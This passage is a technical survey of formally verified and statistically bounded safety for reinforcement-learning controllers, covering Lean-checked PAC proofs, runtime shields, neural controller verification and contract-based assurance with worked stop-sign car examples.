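PAC theorems have also contained errors, even in very simple cases. In *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps*, Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues (2021) used Lean to verify a bound for rules with a single threshold. For example, suppose a car can stop in time from any speed up to an unknown limit t. A learner is given randomly drawn test speeds, each labelled by whether the car stopped in time, and sets its threshold to the highest speed labelled as a success. This threshold is never above t, so the only possible mistake is to reject a safe speed.

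The usual proof uses a range of speeds just below t that has probability exactly ε. If at least one test speed falls in this range, the learner's threshold lies there too, so its error rate is at most ε. All n test speeds miss the range with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which leads to the same formula as the zero-failure rule.

However, a range with probability exactly ε may not exist. If half of all approaches happen at exactly 30 km/h and the other half at 60 km/h, and t is 45 km/h, any range ending at t contains either half of the approaches or none. Two of the three standard textbooks that Tassarotti and colleagues examined wrongly assume that such a range always exists. The correct choice is the highest speed θ for which the range from θ to t, including θ, has probability at least ε. The range without θ then has probability at most ε, as the rest of the proof requires. The third textbook defines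 θ correctly but says only that its properties are "not hard to see", although proving them was the hardest part of the formalization.

The textbooks also skip measurability. Probability theory on the real numbers assigns probabilities only to measurable sets, so a proof has to show that the event "the learner's error is at most ε" is measurable. About a quarter of the formalization deals with such questions. None of this changed the theorem, which the textbooks later prove correctly by more general methods.

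The theorem printed in the paper has a small error that the Lean code does not. It requires one example fewer than the Lean version, in which a vector of "length" n holds n + 1 examples. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the Lean theorem requires 688 examples, while the printed theorem allows 687, for which the chance of failure can reach 0.001003, slightly more than δ.

Bounds for trained neural networks came earlier but relied on stronger assumptions. According to Tassarotti and colleagues, Alexander Bagnall and Gordon Stewart used Coq in 2019 to verify error bounds based on Hoeffding's inequality, both for a separate test set and for a finite set of candidate networks. Rounding the weights to a limited number of values makes the set of candidates finite. Their proof covers only discrete data distributions, takes two standard probability inequalities as axioms, and does not make the bounds tighter.

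Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, removed the restriction to finite sets. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of rules can fit pure noise. Give each of n samples a random sign, +1 or −1, multiply each rule's score on every sample by that sign, and average the results. The complexity R is the expected size of the largest such average that any rule in the class achieves. If all scores lie between −b and b and the samples are i.i.d., then with probability at least 1 − δ, the average score of every rule on the samples differs from its true average by at most

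2R + b√(2 ln(1/δ)/n)

With b = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.001, the second term is about 0.037. The first term depends on the class. For linear rules with bounded weights, the paper's examples, R shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

Measurability again needed special care, because the bound concerns the worst rule in the class, and a maximum over uncountably many rules may not be measurable. If scores change continuously with the weights, the maximum over all real weights equals the maximum over the rational ones, which are countable. Sonoda and colleagues turned this argument into a reusable theorem.

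Formal proofs now also appear alongside new results in learning theory. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that choose among several labels, and its appendix states exactly what Lean has checked. The code has no gaps and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. But the proof of the upper bound on error assumes results from earlier papers, and the last calculation, which leads to the published formula, is not formalized. A later extension to classifiers that output lists of labels has no formal proof. Formalization also led to a stronger lower bound, which compares learners with the best of all possible classifiers, not just the best in the class under study.

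### From the theorem to the running program

These theorems describe algorithms that compute with exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near 100 are about 0.0000076 apart, and adding less than half of that to 100 changes nothing. Suppose a Q-learning program uses ν = 0.8, which Zhang's theorem allows. After about six million steps, the step size is so small that a table entry near 100 does not change even when the target differs from it by 1, whereas the exact algorithm would keep improving it.

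With 64-bit numbers, this happens only after about 5 × 10¹⁷ steps, so it rarely matters in practice. But Zhang's theorem still doesn't apply to the program, because the theorem allows a small extra error in each update only if that error shrinks in proportion to the square of the step size, and rounding errors don't. A theorem about the actual program would have to guarantee that the table ends up close to the correct values, rather than that it converges to them.

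The difference between tables and deep networks is larger. The Lean proof of Q-learning covers only tables, and the linear method evaluates a policy without improving it. Q-learning can fail to converge without a table, so an engineer using a deep network would need a theorem with further assumptions about the network.

A proof assistant also cannot check where the samples come from. Lean confirms that the table converges if the samples come from one fixed, irreducible Markov process, but not that traffic is such a process or that test drives are independent.

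The program may also contain ordinary bugs. Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues note that earlier methods for adding formal safety constraints to reinforcement learning leave the learning code in the trusted computing base, the part of a system that must be correct but that nobody has verified. Verifying such code used to take years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its Claude models proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 test programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

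The proofs are about machine code, so they do not depend on the compiler being correct. The Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026) gives their total length as about 180 million lines of Rocq.

A similar proof for a Q-learning program would show that the program does not crash, but not that it computes the right update. Proving that the update is right would require showing that the code matches a specification of the algorithm. OpenNET mentions one proof of this type from the same project, which shows that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code follows its published standard. To connect such a proof to a convergence theorem, an engineer would also have to account for rounding errors.

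### Proofs written by AI

Zhang began the Q-learning project with no knowledge of Lean and finished it in three months of part-time work, using language models to learn Lean, find existing theorems and prove small lemmas. In November 2025, Zhang judged that language models could not complete the project alone or with little help. About 1,000 of the project's roughly 10,000 lines were needed to prove a single formula about conditional averages that is obvious to a human reader.

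Zhang thought that models could often prove a statement already written in formal language, but could not reliably translate statements from ordinary mathematics or design a framework for others to extend. Zhang's example was Gauss, an AI agent that had formalized the strong prime number theorem. Gauss relied on an 83-page plan that people had written and repeatedly revised. The plan was detailed enough to state that the absolute value of a positive number is the number itself.

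This judgement was out of date by September 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, about 1,300 times as many as Zhang's, and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. The agents wrote the definitions and intermediate statements, and people's only mathematical input was occasional instructions about what to do next.

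Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reported that 1,000 agents had proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them. The new proof was one seventh as long. This second run is weaker evidence than the September run about the skills Zhang doubted, because the agents received 60 statements to prove, the definitions those statements use and 47 lemmas already proved in September. The September run suggests that agents could now formalize much of the remaining theory of reinforcement learning.

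Fermat's Last Theorem has one advantage over a learning theorem because its statement is about whole numbers and their powers, and Lean's mathematical library already contained it. Anthropic used a comparison program to confirm that the agents had proved exactly that statement, so a faulty definition written along the way could have wasted their time but could not have made the final theorem wrong. The statement of Zhang's theorem depends on definitions of an MDP, a policy, an irreducible process and a probability distribution over infinite runs. An error in any of these would change the theorem's meaning, and Lean would still accept the proof.

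The worst case is a set of assumptions that nothing can satisfy. If a mistake in the definition of "irreducible" excluded every process, Lean would accept a proof that Q-learning converges after a single step, because the claim would apply to no process. One safeguard is to prove that a concrete example meets the assumptions. CertRL's example is a turtle on a five-by-five grid that, a quarter of the time, moves opposite to the direction it chose. The library contains a proof that this grid is an MDP under CertRL's definition, so the library's theorems apply to at least one real case.

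## Proofs that a system is safe whatever the controller learns

An engineer can prove that a car is safe even while it is still learning, when a convergence theorem puts no limit on what it does. The proof shows that the car is safe as long as every action meets a simple condition. A small program called a shield checks each action the learner proposes before it takes effect, and replaces any that fails with one that passes.

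The proof does not refer to the learner, so the learner can be a table, a deep network or a random number generator, and it can change at every step. The engineer has to trust only the shield, the proof and the system model. The safety filter in Oh and colleagues' theorem works in the same way, but the theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists. Engineers can use differential dynamic logic, a formal language for physical systems under software control, to build a shield and prove that it keeps the system safe.

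### The stop-sign car as a hybrid program

A hybrid program combines ordinary program steps with differential equations. Fulton and colleagues describe the stop-sign car with a formula like this one, where T is the longest time between two control decisions:

```
v² ≤ 2b(m − x)  and  v ≥ 0  and  A ≥ 0  and  b > 0   →
[ { { a := −b   ∪   ?(2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(AT² + 2Tv)); a := A };
    t := 0;
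    { x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1   &   v ≥ 0 and t ≤ T }
  }* ]  x ≤ m
```

The first line gives the starting conditions. In the second, := sets a variable, ∪ lets the controller choose either option, and ? lets the program continue only if a test succeeds. The fourth line describes the car's motion, which continues for any time up to T and never goes backward. The star repeats the loop any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible execution". The whole formula means that a car that starts slowly enough to stop in time never passes the sign, whichever permitted actions its controller chooses.

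The car may always brake, but it may accelerate only if

2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(AT² + 2Tv)

The right-hand side divided by 2b is the distance the car covers if it accelerates for the full interval T and then brakes to a stop. Suppose the car is moving at 10 m/s, with b = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and T = 0.1 seconds. The right-hand side is 100 + 7 × 2.02 = 114.14, and dividing by 2b = 10 gives 11.4 metres. The car covers 1.0 metres while accelerating to 10.2 m/s and 10.4 metres while braking. If it braked immediately, it would need 10 metres.

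The proof uses an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true in every round of the loop. Here the invariant is v² ≤ 2b(m − x), which means that the car can still stop in time. It is one of the starting conditions, and it implies x ≤ m because v² is never negative. What remains is to show that neither action can break it. Let D be the difference 2b(m − x) − v²:

- While the car brakes, 2b(m − x) shrinks at a rate of 2bv and v² shrinks at the same rate, so D does not change.
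- If the car accelerates for t seconds, D falls by (A + b)(At² + 2tv). The fall is largest when t = T, and the test allows acceleration only if D is at least that large beforehand.

D therefore never becomes negative, however many rounds the loop runs. This establishes "never pass the sign" for unlimited time, which finite data from an unknown environment cannot do. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks each step of such proofs. Fulton and Platzer point out in *Safe AI for CPS* that no algorithm can settle every formula of this kind, so people have to guide the harder proofs.

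### Justified speculative control

In 2018, Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, used proofs like this one to constrain reinforcement learning. From a proved formula, a tool called ModelPlex derives two runtime monitors, together with proofs that they are correct:

- The controller monitor checks each proposed action before the car carries it out. For the stop-sign car, full braking always passes, and acceleration passes only if the braking inequality holds.
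- The model monitor checks afterwards whether the car moved as the equations predict. After t seconds at acceleration a, its position should have increased by vt + at²/2 and its speed by at.

Their algorithm is called justified speculative control. As long as the last movement passed the model monitor, the learner may choose only actions that pass the controller monitor. If the movement failed the model monitor, the learner may choose any action. The safe actions were derived from a model that has just turned out to be wrong, so the proof no longer gives a reason to prefer them.

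Fulton and Platzer proved that if the environment behaves as the model describes, every state reached during learning is safe, whatever learning algorithm the engineer uses. The guarantee also holds for the policy the engineer extracts after training, if a known safe fallback is available.

They tested the method on a simulated car that follows another car and can brake, accelerate or hold its speed relative to the leader. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policy from all 12,848 starting states where a crash was avoidable.

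| Outcome | Ordinary Q-learning | Q-learning with monitors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes | 10,492 | 0 |
| Falls too far behind | 2,284 | 12,375 |
| Follows steadily | 72 | 473 |

The monitors eliminated crashes, as the theorem requires, but the car still fell too far behind the lead car from 96 percent of starting states. The paper's text describes falling behind as less common with the monitors, but its figures show the opposite. The model allows a car to drop back indefinitely, so the safety proof does not help the learner keep up. With more training, the car followed steadily from more starting states, 289 after 1,000 steps and 473 after 100,000.

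### What a shield costs in performance

A shield acts as part of the learner's environment. If the learner proposes to accelerate five metres before the sign and the shield brakes instead, the learner records the result as the effect of "accelerate". As long as the shield's rules stay fixed, the car and the shield together form an ordinary MDP, so under the usual conditions Q-learning converges to the best permitted policy while the shield keeps the car safe at every step.

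It also means the engineer has to keep the shield after training. A learner that always proposes to accelerate near the sign may score perfectly with the shield in place, because the shield does the braking. Without the shield, the same policy would drive past the sign.

A stricter shield can rule out better policies. The hybrid program above allows only full braking or full acceleration. At 10 m/s and 11.2 metres from the sign, it forces the car to brake fully, although coasting for another tenth of a second would leave 10.2 metres, which is enough to stop. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) uses a finer rule, allowing any acceleration between −b and A that satisfies the braking inequality when substituted for A. Coasting then requires 11.0 metres, so the car may coast.

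Oh and colleagues proved that filtering does not reduce performance in the long run, but their theorem applies only to the least restrictive filter. This filter is impractical to compute exactly for systems with many state variables, so they approximated it in their experiments. There, a simulated car with more than 40 sensor readings had to reach a goal among pillars in one task and circle quickly inside a walled square in the other.

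One filter simulated each proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and approved the action only if the car came safely to rest. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each task, and final performance matched or exceeded that of learners without a filter. On the circling task, the car also learned faster, probably because it spent no time on crashes. A second filter relied on a neural network's estimate of which states were safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred without a filter.

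Fulton and colleagues penalised the learner whenever the shield rejected an action, so that it would learn to avoid proposing unsafe actions. They found that performance fell and that the penalty did not steer the learner away from unsafe states.

### When the model is wrong

A model monitor detects an error only after the car has moved, which may be too late. Suppose the car is 11.5 metres from the sign at 10 m/s, so the shield permits acceleration, but the road is icy and the brakes deliver only 2 m/s². A tenth of a second later, the car is moving at 10.2 m/s with 10.5 metres left, and it needs 26 metres to stop. The monitor detects the mismatch after the first tenth of a second of braking, which reduces the speed by 0.2 m/s instead of the predicted 0.5 m/s, but by then no action can prevent an overshoot.

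Justified speculative control offers no guarantee in this situation, but it performed well in simulation when errors were small. Fulton and Platzer shifted the cars' relative position by two units on 5 percent of steps. After 100,000 training steps, the policy crashed from 5 starting states, compared with 10,561 for ordinary Q-learning. With shifts on half of all steps, the policy crashed from 41 starting states. Rewarding the learner for returning to states where the model's predictions were accurate reduced that number to 34.

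The engineer can instead build the error into the model. In *Safe AI for CPS*, the car's actual acceleration may differ from the commanded one by any amount within known limits. If the stop-sign car could accelerate up to 1 m/s² more than commanded, or brake 1 m/s² less, it would need 14.3 metres of room instead of 11.4 to be allowed to accelerate. Fulton and Platzer insist that the proof also cover unlikely disturbances, because they may still happen on a long drive.

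A car that allows for the worst case on every road is slow on good ones. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) uses several candidate models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. The algorithm discards a candidate when an observed movement contradicts it. At each step, the car may take only actions that are safe under all the remaining candidates.

Suppose the candidate models are a dry road, where the brakes deliver 5 m/s², and a wet one, where they deliver 3 m/s². At 10 m/s, the wet model requires about 18 metres before the car may accelerate, and the car must follow this limit at first. Braking for a tenth of a second slows the car by 0.5 m/s on a dry road and 0.3 m/s on a wet one. If the car measures a drop of 0.5 m/s, the algorithm discards the wet model, and the car then needs only 11.4 metres.

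Fulton and Platzer proved that the car stays safe throughout if one of the candidate models is correct and some action is always safe under all the models not yet discarded. The second condition can fail, for example when an obstacle might move left or right and each model rules out the only action that is safe under the other. They also proved an asymptotic guarantee that the algorithm eventually discards a wrong model with probability 1 if every state offers a safe action that would expose that model as wrong and the learner takes such actions often enough.

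In a simulation of 1,000 episodes, an unknown factor scaled the following car's acceleration. The car with several candidate models never crashed, while one using justified speculative control crashed 204 times and earned much less reward. Fulton and Platzer had translated the monitors into Python by hand for convenience, so the formal proofs did not cover the program they ran. They note that a verified compiler for such models could extend the proofs to the running program.

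The requirement that one candidate be correct is strict because that candidate must stay correct as conditions change. If both candidates describe a road whose surface never changes, a car that has ruled out the wet model has no protection at the next puddle. For a task with separate stages, such as an intersection followed by a pedestrian crossing, the algorithm can restore all the candidates at the start of each stage.

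A finite list also cannot cover every possible braking force. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proves safety once for a whole family of models with unknown quantities. In one example, a train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown. The shield uses a lower limit for θ and an upper limit for φ, and tightens both as measurements arrive.

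If a vehicle's commanded deceleration is 5 m/s², the limits θ ≥ 0.8 and φ ≤ 0.5 guarantee at least 3.5 m/s² of braking, so the vehicle can stop from 10 m/s within 14.3 metres. If measurements tighten the limits to θ ≥ 0.95 and φ ≤ 0.1, the guaranteed braking rises to 4.65 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to 10.8 metres. The proof requires that tighter limits never turn a safe state into an unsafe one.

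The measurements contain random noise, so a new limit has some probability of being wrong. The engineer sets a maximum for the total probability of error, such as one in a million, and each update uses up part of it. The learner can help decide when to update and how to weight the measurements, but it can't use the measured values to do so. Otherwise, it could take many measurements and keep only the favourable ones.

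An adaptive shield also complicates the convergence argument, because the learner's environment changes whenever the shield does. Oh and colleagues assume a fixed filter, so their theorem applies only once the shield's limits stop changing.

### Shields that depend on cameras

The braking inequality depends on the distance to the sign, which a camera does not measure directly. FOSSIL, developed by Fulton and colleagues, finds safety-relevant objects by comparing parts of the image with stored pictures of them. The shield uses only the positions of these objects, while the learner receives the whole image.

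Fulton and colleagues tested the method on the Atari game Road Runner, in which a bird has to avoid a coyote and cars while collecting seed. The shield only needs to locate the coyote and the cars, so the engineer can leave the seed out of the safety model, and the learner can still learn to collect it. They acknowledge that they have not shown that the image matching is robust.

Hunt and colleagues replaced the image matching with a neural object detector, which they trained on artificial scenes made by pasting one picture of each object onto a background at many positions and angles. Their proof assumes that the detector finds every relevant object and places it within a known distance of its true position. The shield allows for the largest possible error. If the detector can misplace the sign by half a metre, the car must measure a distance of 11.9 metres instead of 11.4 before it may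 accelerate.

Experiments on four simulated tasks compared PPO, a standard deep learning algorithm, with and without a shield. PPO took between 3,733 and 13,983 unsafe actions per task without the shield and none with it. The shield reduced the reward little or not at all, and on a car-following task the reward rose from 529 to 967.

One of the tasks gave the learner an incentive to collide with obstacles, because it rewarded cleaning up messes and each collision created new ones. The shield blocked the collisions regardless of how much reward they could lead to.

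All these results depend on the assumption about the detector. Half a metre of error adds half a metre to the required distance, but no safety margin helps if the camera misses the sign. An engineer has to measure a real detector's error rate and account for it separately in the proof.

### Verifying the neural controller itself

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, prove that a network is safe without a shield by checking it against the same monitor that a shield would use. For the stop-sign car, they would have to show that the network never accelerates in a state where the invariant holds but the braking inequality fails. The loop proof then applies directly to the network, for unlimited time.

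Braking conditions contain terms such as v², but most tools for verifying neural networks accept only linear constraints. One verification program approximates the nonlinear terms with straight segments, then checks any apparent counterexamples exactly.

They applied it to neural networks that advise pilots on how to avoid another aircraft. Each network had 270 units and handled one of eight possible previous advisories. When the other aircraft was in level flight, two of the networks were safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe, and mapping all the failures took roughly four to five and a half hours per network. In one case, a network told the pilot to climb and then to descend, which led to a near collision six seconds later.

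A controller can perform well in tests and still fail such a check. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in gusty wind. It did very well on average, but verification showed it was unsafe in large parts of its input space because of unlikely gusts.

For many systems, nobody has a proved set of safe actions to check the controller's actions against. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) instead verifies the closed loop for a fixed number of steps. It represents the system's motion as a known neural network and calculates, for each step, a box that contains every state the system could reach at that step. If no box overlaps an unsafe region, the controller is safe for that many steps. The boxes also include states that the system cannot reach, and this excess tends to grow with the number of steps.

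They therefore train the controller to keep the boxes small and safe. Training starts with one step and gradually adds more, and the program keeps returning to starting regions that came close to failing. If one controller cannot cover all starting states, the program trains separate ones for different regions. The table compares the results with the best of five earlier learning methods.

| Task | State variables | Steps verified | Earlier best | Reward | Earlier best reward |
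| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Car, moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| Drone in a plane, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| Drone in a plane, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

At ten decisions per second, 80 steps would cover eight seconds of driving and 15 steps would cover a second and a half of flight. Wu and colleagues concede that a guarantee over a limited number of steps is weaker than the one an invariant gives. The proofs also apply only to the neural model of the motion.

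Beyond the verified steps, the evidence for safety is statistical. None of the ten million starting states sampled for each task led to a failure within 500 steps. By the zero-failure rule, the failure rate under that sampling distribution is at most about 0.7 in a million, with 99.9% confidence (δ = 0.001).

In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020), Anderson, Verma and colleagues said that repeatedly verifying neural networks during learning was computationally infeasible, and they verified simpler symbolic policies instead. Wu and colleagues showed that repeated verification is possible for small systems. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) extends the approach to motion in continuous time, and uses the calculated boundaries both to train controllers and to plan a robot's movements.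 *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) repairs controllers that have already been trained.

Network size remains a serious obstacle. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the practical limit for this kind of analysis at hundreds of neurons, while modern motion planners have millions. It leaves the planner unverified and uses a small, verified controller to follow the planned path. The planner can then be any size, because the safety proof covers only the small controller and the paths it has to follow.

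## Joining statistical bounds to a formal proof

A safety proof for a car with a camera needs a premise about the camera, such as a limit on how far it misplaces a stop sign. Nobody can yet prove such a premise for the large networks that process camera images, but tests can support it up to some error rate. Researchers disagree about how much of the safety argument should rest on tests and how much on proof.

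Fulton and colleagues call a purely statistical approach to certification "intractable". Showing that a self-driving car is safe would take an unrealistic amount of driving, and the manufacturer would have to start again after even a slight modification. They cite the fatal accidents involving the Boeing 737 MAX and an Uber test car in Arizona as warnings against assuming that a system stays safe after a small change.

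In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues argue that existing verification methods cannot deliver provable guarantees for systems with learned parts. Tools that calculate guaranteed bounds can handle up to about 10,000 hidden units, while state-of-the-art networks have millions. Bensalem and colleagues propose PAC guarantees instead, and concede that these are weaker than a proof that failures never happen.

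The two positions are compatible. Fulton and colleagues object to certifying the whole car by testing alone, and Bensalem and colleagues object to relying on proofs about large networks. An engineer can prove that the braking logic is safe given a good enough position estimate, and test how often the estimate is good enough.

### Contracts

A contract states what a component guarantees if stated assumptions about its inputs hold. For the stop-sign car, the camera's contract might be "If the lens is clean, the estimated position of the sign is never more than half a metre too far down the road." A run with a dirty lens satisfies this contract automatically, so someone has to show separately that the lens is clean.

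Suppose an engineer has proved that the car stays behind the sign on every run that satisfies the contract and has a clean lens. A shield with an extra half metre of margin allows such a proof. If the lens is always clean, the car can pass the sign only on runs that violate the contract, so

P(the car passes the sign) ≤ P(a run violates the contract) ≤ ε

The first inequality comes from the proof. The second comes from tests and holds with confidence 1 − δ, so the conclusion holds with the same confidence. By the zero-failure rule, 688 runs without a contract violation are enough to bound the overall failure rate at 1 percent with δ = 0.001.

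The engineer could have used the same 688 runs to check directly whether the car passes the sign. That would often give a tighter bound, because a misjudged position does not always cause an overshoot. A contract is more useful when the component is cheaper to test than the car, when its supplier has already tested it, or when the rest of the car changes. After fitting new brakes, for example, the engineer can redo the proof and may be able to keep the camera tests.

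This partly answers the objection that every modification requires complete recertification. In their research agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that engineers may not have to verify the entire system again after updating a learned component if the new version satisfies the same contracts and interface requirements.

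If tests show with confidence at least 1 − δᵢ that each component i violates its contract with probability at most εᵢ, then by the union bound the system fails with probability at most ε₁ + ε₂ + …, with confidence at least 1 − (δ₁ + δ₂ + …). This holds even if the failures are related.

Dividing a system into many parts can increase the number of test runs needed. To keep the totals at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001 with ten components, an engineer could assign each component a tenth of both (ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.0001). Each component then needs 9,206 runs without a failure, or 92,060 in total if the engineer tests them separately, compared with 688 for the complete system.

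Redundant components offer a much better bound, but only if their failures are independent. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two independent components each fail at most once in n cases, they fail together at most once in n² cases. If a camera and a radar each miss the sign once in a thousand approaches, and their misses are independent, both miss it once in a million. But if heavy sleet always makes them miss it on the same approaches, both miss it once in a thousand.

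### From frames to hours

Engineers often measure perception errors per image, while a safety proof needs the estimate to be good enough throughout a run. Suppose a camera delivers ten frames a second and the software misplaces the sign in one frame out of 10,000. An hour of driving contains 36,000 frames, so the expected number of errors is 3.6. If errors are independent, the probability of an hour without any is

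(1 − 0.0001)^36,000 ≈ 2.7 percent

Without independence, the union bound limits the probability of at least one error to 360 percent, which is no limit at all.

For a 99 percent chance of an error-free hour, the union bound requires an error rate of at most 0.01/36,000, or about 0.00000028 per frame. Establishing this rate at δ = 0.001 takes about 25 million independent test frames without an error. Consecutive frames from one drive show nearly the same scene, so they are not independent.

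Twenty-five million frames is about 690 hours of video. The engineer could instead treat each hour as one sample and collect 688 independent hours without an error. This gives the same guarantee, no matter how the frames within an hour depend on each other, so it is usually better to state and test a contract for whole runs.

A more tolerant contract needs much less data. Suppose the car uses the median of its last three position estimates, and the engineer proves that it stays safe as long as no three consecutive frames contain two or more errors. If errors are independent and occur at rate p, a given group of three frames violates this condition with probability at most 3p². An error rate of 0.0003 per frame then gives a 99 percent chance of an hour without a violation, and about 23,000 independent frames are enough to establish that rate.

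The proof has to allow for the delay this causes. When a sign first comes into view, the car needs a second correct frame before the median is reliable, and at 10 m/s it travels a metre during each additional frame.

### ScenicProver

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) automatically combines evidence from tests and proofs. The engineer describes the possible traffic and weather as a probability distribution, divides the system into components, and writes contracts for them. The evidence for a contract can be simulated runs, a proof in Lean, or a declared assumption. The tool then calculates a bound for the whole system and lists the evidence behind it.

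If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, ScenicProver derives a lower bound of p₁ + p₂ − 1 on the probability that both hold. This is the union bound applied to the probabilities of failure. The tool multiplies the confidence levels, assuming that the two pieces of evidence are independent. This assumption makes little difference, since two confidence levels of 99.9 percent combine to 99.8001 percent with it and 99.8 percent without it.

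Their first case study is an emergency braking system that must keep a simulated car more than 5 metres behind the one in front. The car has three distance sensors:

- a radar, assumed accurate if the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide
- a laser, assumed accurate in clear weather
- a camera, with no guarantee

The system takes the median of the three readings. If the radar and the laser are both accurate, the median is accurate too, whatever the camera reports, because it always lies between their two readings or equals one of them. Vin and colleagues proved this in Lean. The radar and the laser are both accurate in about 35 percent of the scenes, so the tool counts those scenes as successes without simulating them and uses its computing time on the rest.

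After eight hours of testing, the tool reported that the car keeps its distance with probability at least 94.59 percent, at 99.8 percent confidence. Without the sensor guarantees, the lower bound was 91.55 percent. Both bounds rely on the assumption that full braking works as specified in at least 99 percent of runs.

The paper's test records cast doubt on the higher figure. When the tool sampled scenes from all conditions, the distance estimate was accurate in 93.88 percent of 3,594 valid runs. Yet the argument that uses the sensor guarantees gives a lower bound of 95.59 percent for the same contract in the same scenario. The difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance. One possible explanation is that the simulated sensors sometimes violated their assumed guarantees, in which case the proof about the median would still be valid but one of its premises would be false.

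For the braking system, the comparison test counted runs in which the distance estimate was off by more than 0.1 metres, not runs in which the car came too close. It was therefore not quite the test of the system as a monolith that Vin and colleagues describe. Testing the distance between the cars directly might have given a better figure than either method.

The second case study, a drone flying along a wall in simulated wind, does include a direct test. The drone must stay more than a metre from the wall and the floor, and approach them when it is far away. It completed 1,752 simulated flights without a failure, which gives a success rate of at least 99.61 percent at 99.9 percent confidence. With contracts, the tool simulated 1,738 flights and counted another 1,980 as successes because they met the rated conditions of the sensors and the airframe. The total of 3,718 raises the bound to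 99.81 percent.

The contracts halved the bound on the failure rate because the proof covered about half of the conditions. If a proof covers a fraction q of all conditions, the bound becomes about 1/(1 − q) times tighter for the same number of simulated runs. A thousandfold improvement would require a proof that covers 99.9 percent of the conditions, including nearly all the difficult ones.

The proofs are becoming faster to write. Vin and colleagues spent considerable time writing the Lean proofs for the braking system by hand, while the AI tool Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the theorem statements from the contracts, and Lean checks the proofs, so an AI-written proof requires no extra trust. The assumptions about sensors and airframes still have to come from manufacturers or physical tests, and all the simulated evidence depends on the simulator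 being realistic.

### Probabilities inside the system model

The union bound counts every contract violation as a system failure, although a controller can often recover from one. Probabilistic model checking accounts for recovery by putting the errors into the system model and calculating how likely they are to lead to an accident.

Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, applied this approach to networks that advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. In their model, a pilot responds to each advisory a second late and accelerates in the wrong direction 20 percent of the time. The method has three steps:

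1. Divide the possible altitudes, vertical speeds and times to the encounter into small cells.
2. Use a verification tool to find every advisory that the network could give somewhere in each cell.
3. Starting from the cells that count as a near collision, repeatedly update each cell's risk until the values settle.

The risk R of a cell c is

R(c) = max over a of Σ pᵢ × Rᵢ

Here a ranges over the advisories possible in the cell, pᵢ is the probability of the ith combination of accelerations, and Rᵢ is the highest risk among the cells that combination could lead to. Because the formula takes the worst case over advisories and next cells, its result is never below the true risk in the model.

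The probability of a near collision was at most 6.05 percent from any starting state 40 seconds before the encounter. A near collision means the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The union bound would have been useless here, because a 20 percent chance of a wrong response in each of 40 seconds adds up to 800 percent. The calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores.

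The result depends strongly on the size of the cells. In a simpler version, where the other aircraft starts by descending at 90 feet per second, 340,000 cells gave a bound of 100 percent. Using 12 million cells, concentrated where the risk changed most, gave 2.68 percent. The networks had only four numerical inputs, and Katz and colleagues say the method will not scale well to inputs such as images.

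Bacci and Parker, in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar method, MOSAIC, for controllers whose hardware sometimes fails. They assume the equations of motion are known exactly and each command has a 20 percent chance of being carried out twice. MOSAIC represents sets of states as boxes and splits them until the network chooses the same action everywhere in a box. It then calculates an upper bound on the probability of failure from each starting box.

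MOSAIC was tested on two standard problems, balancing a pendulum upright and balancing a pole on a cart. For some starting regions, it proved that failure was impossible within the time limit, which was only seven control steps. Even for this short limit, the pendulum analysis needed up to 225,000 abstract states and about 50 minutes.

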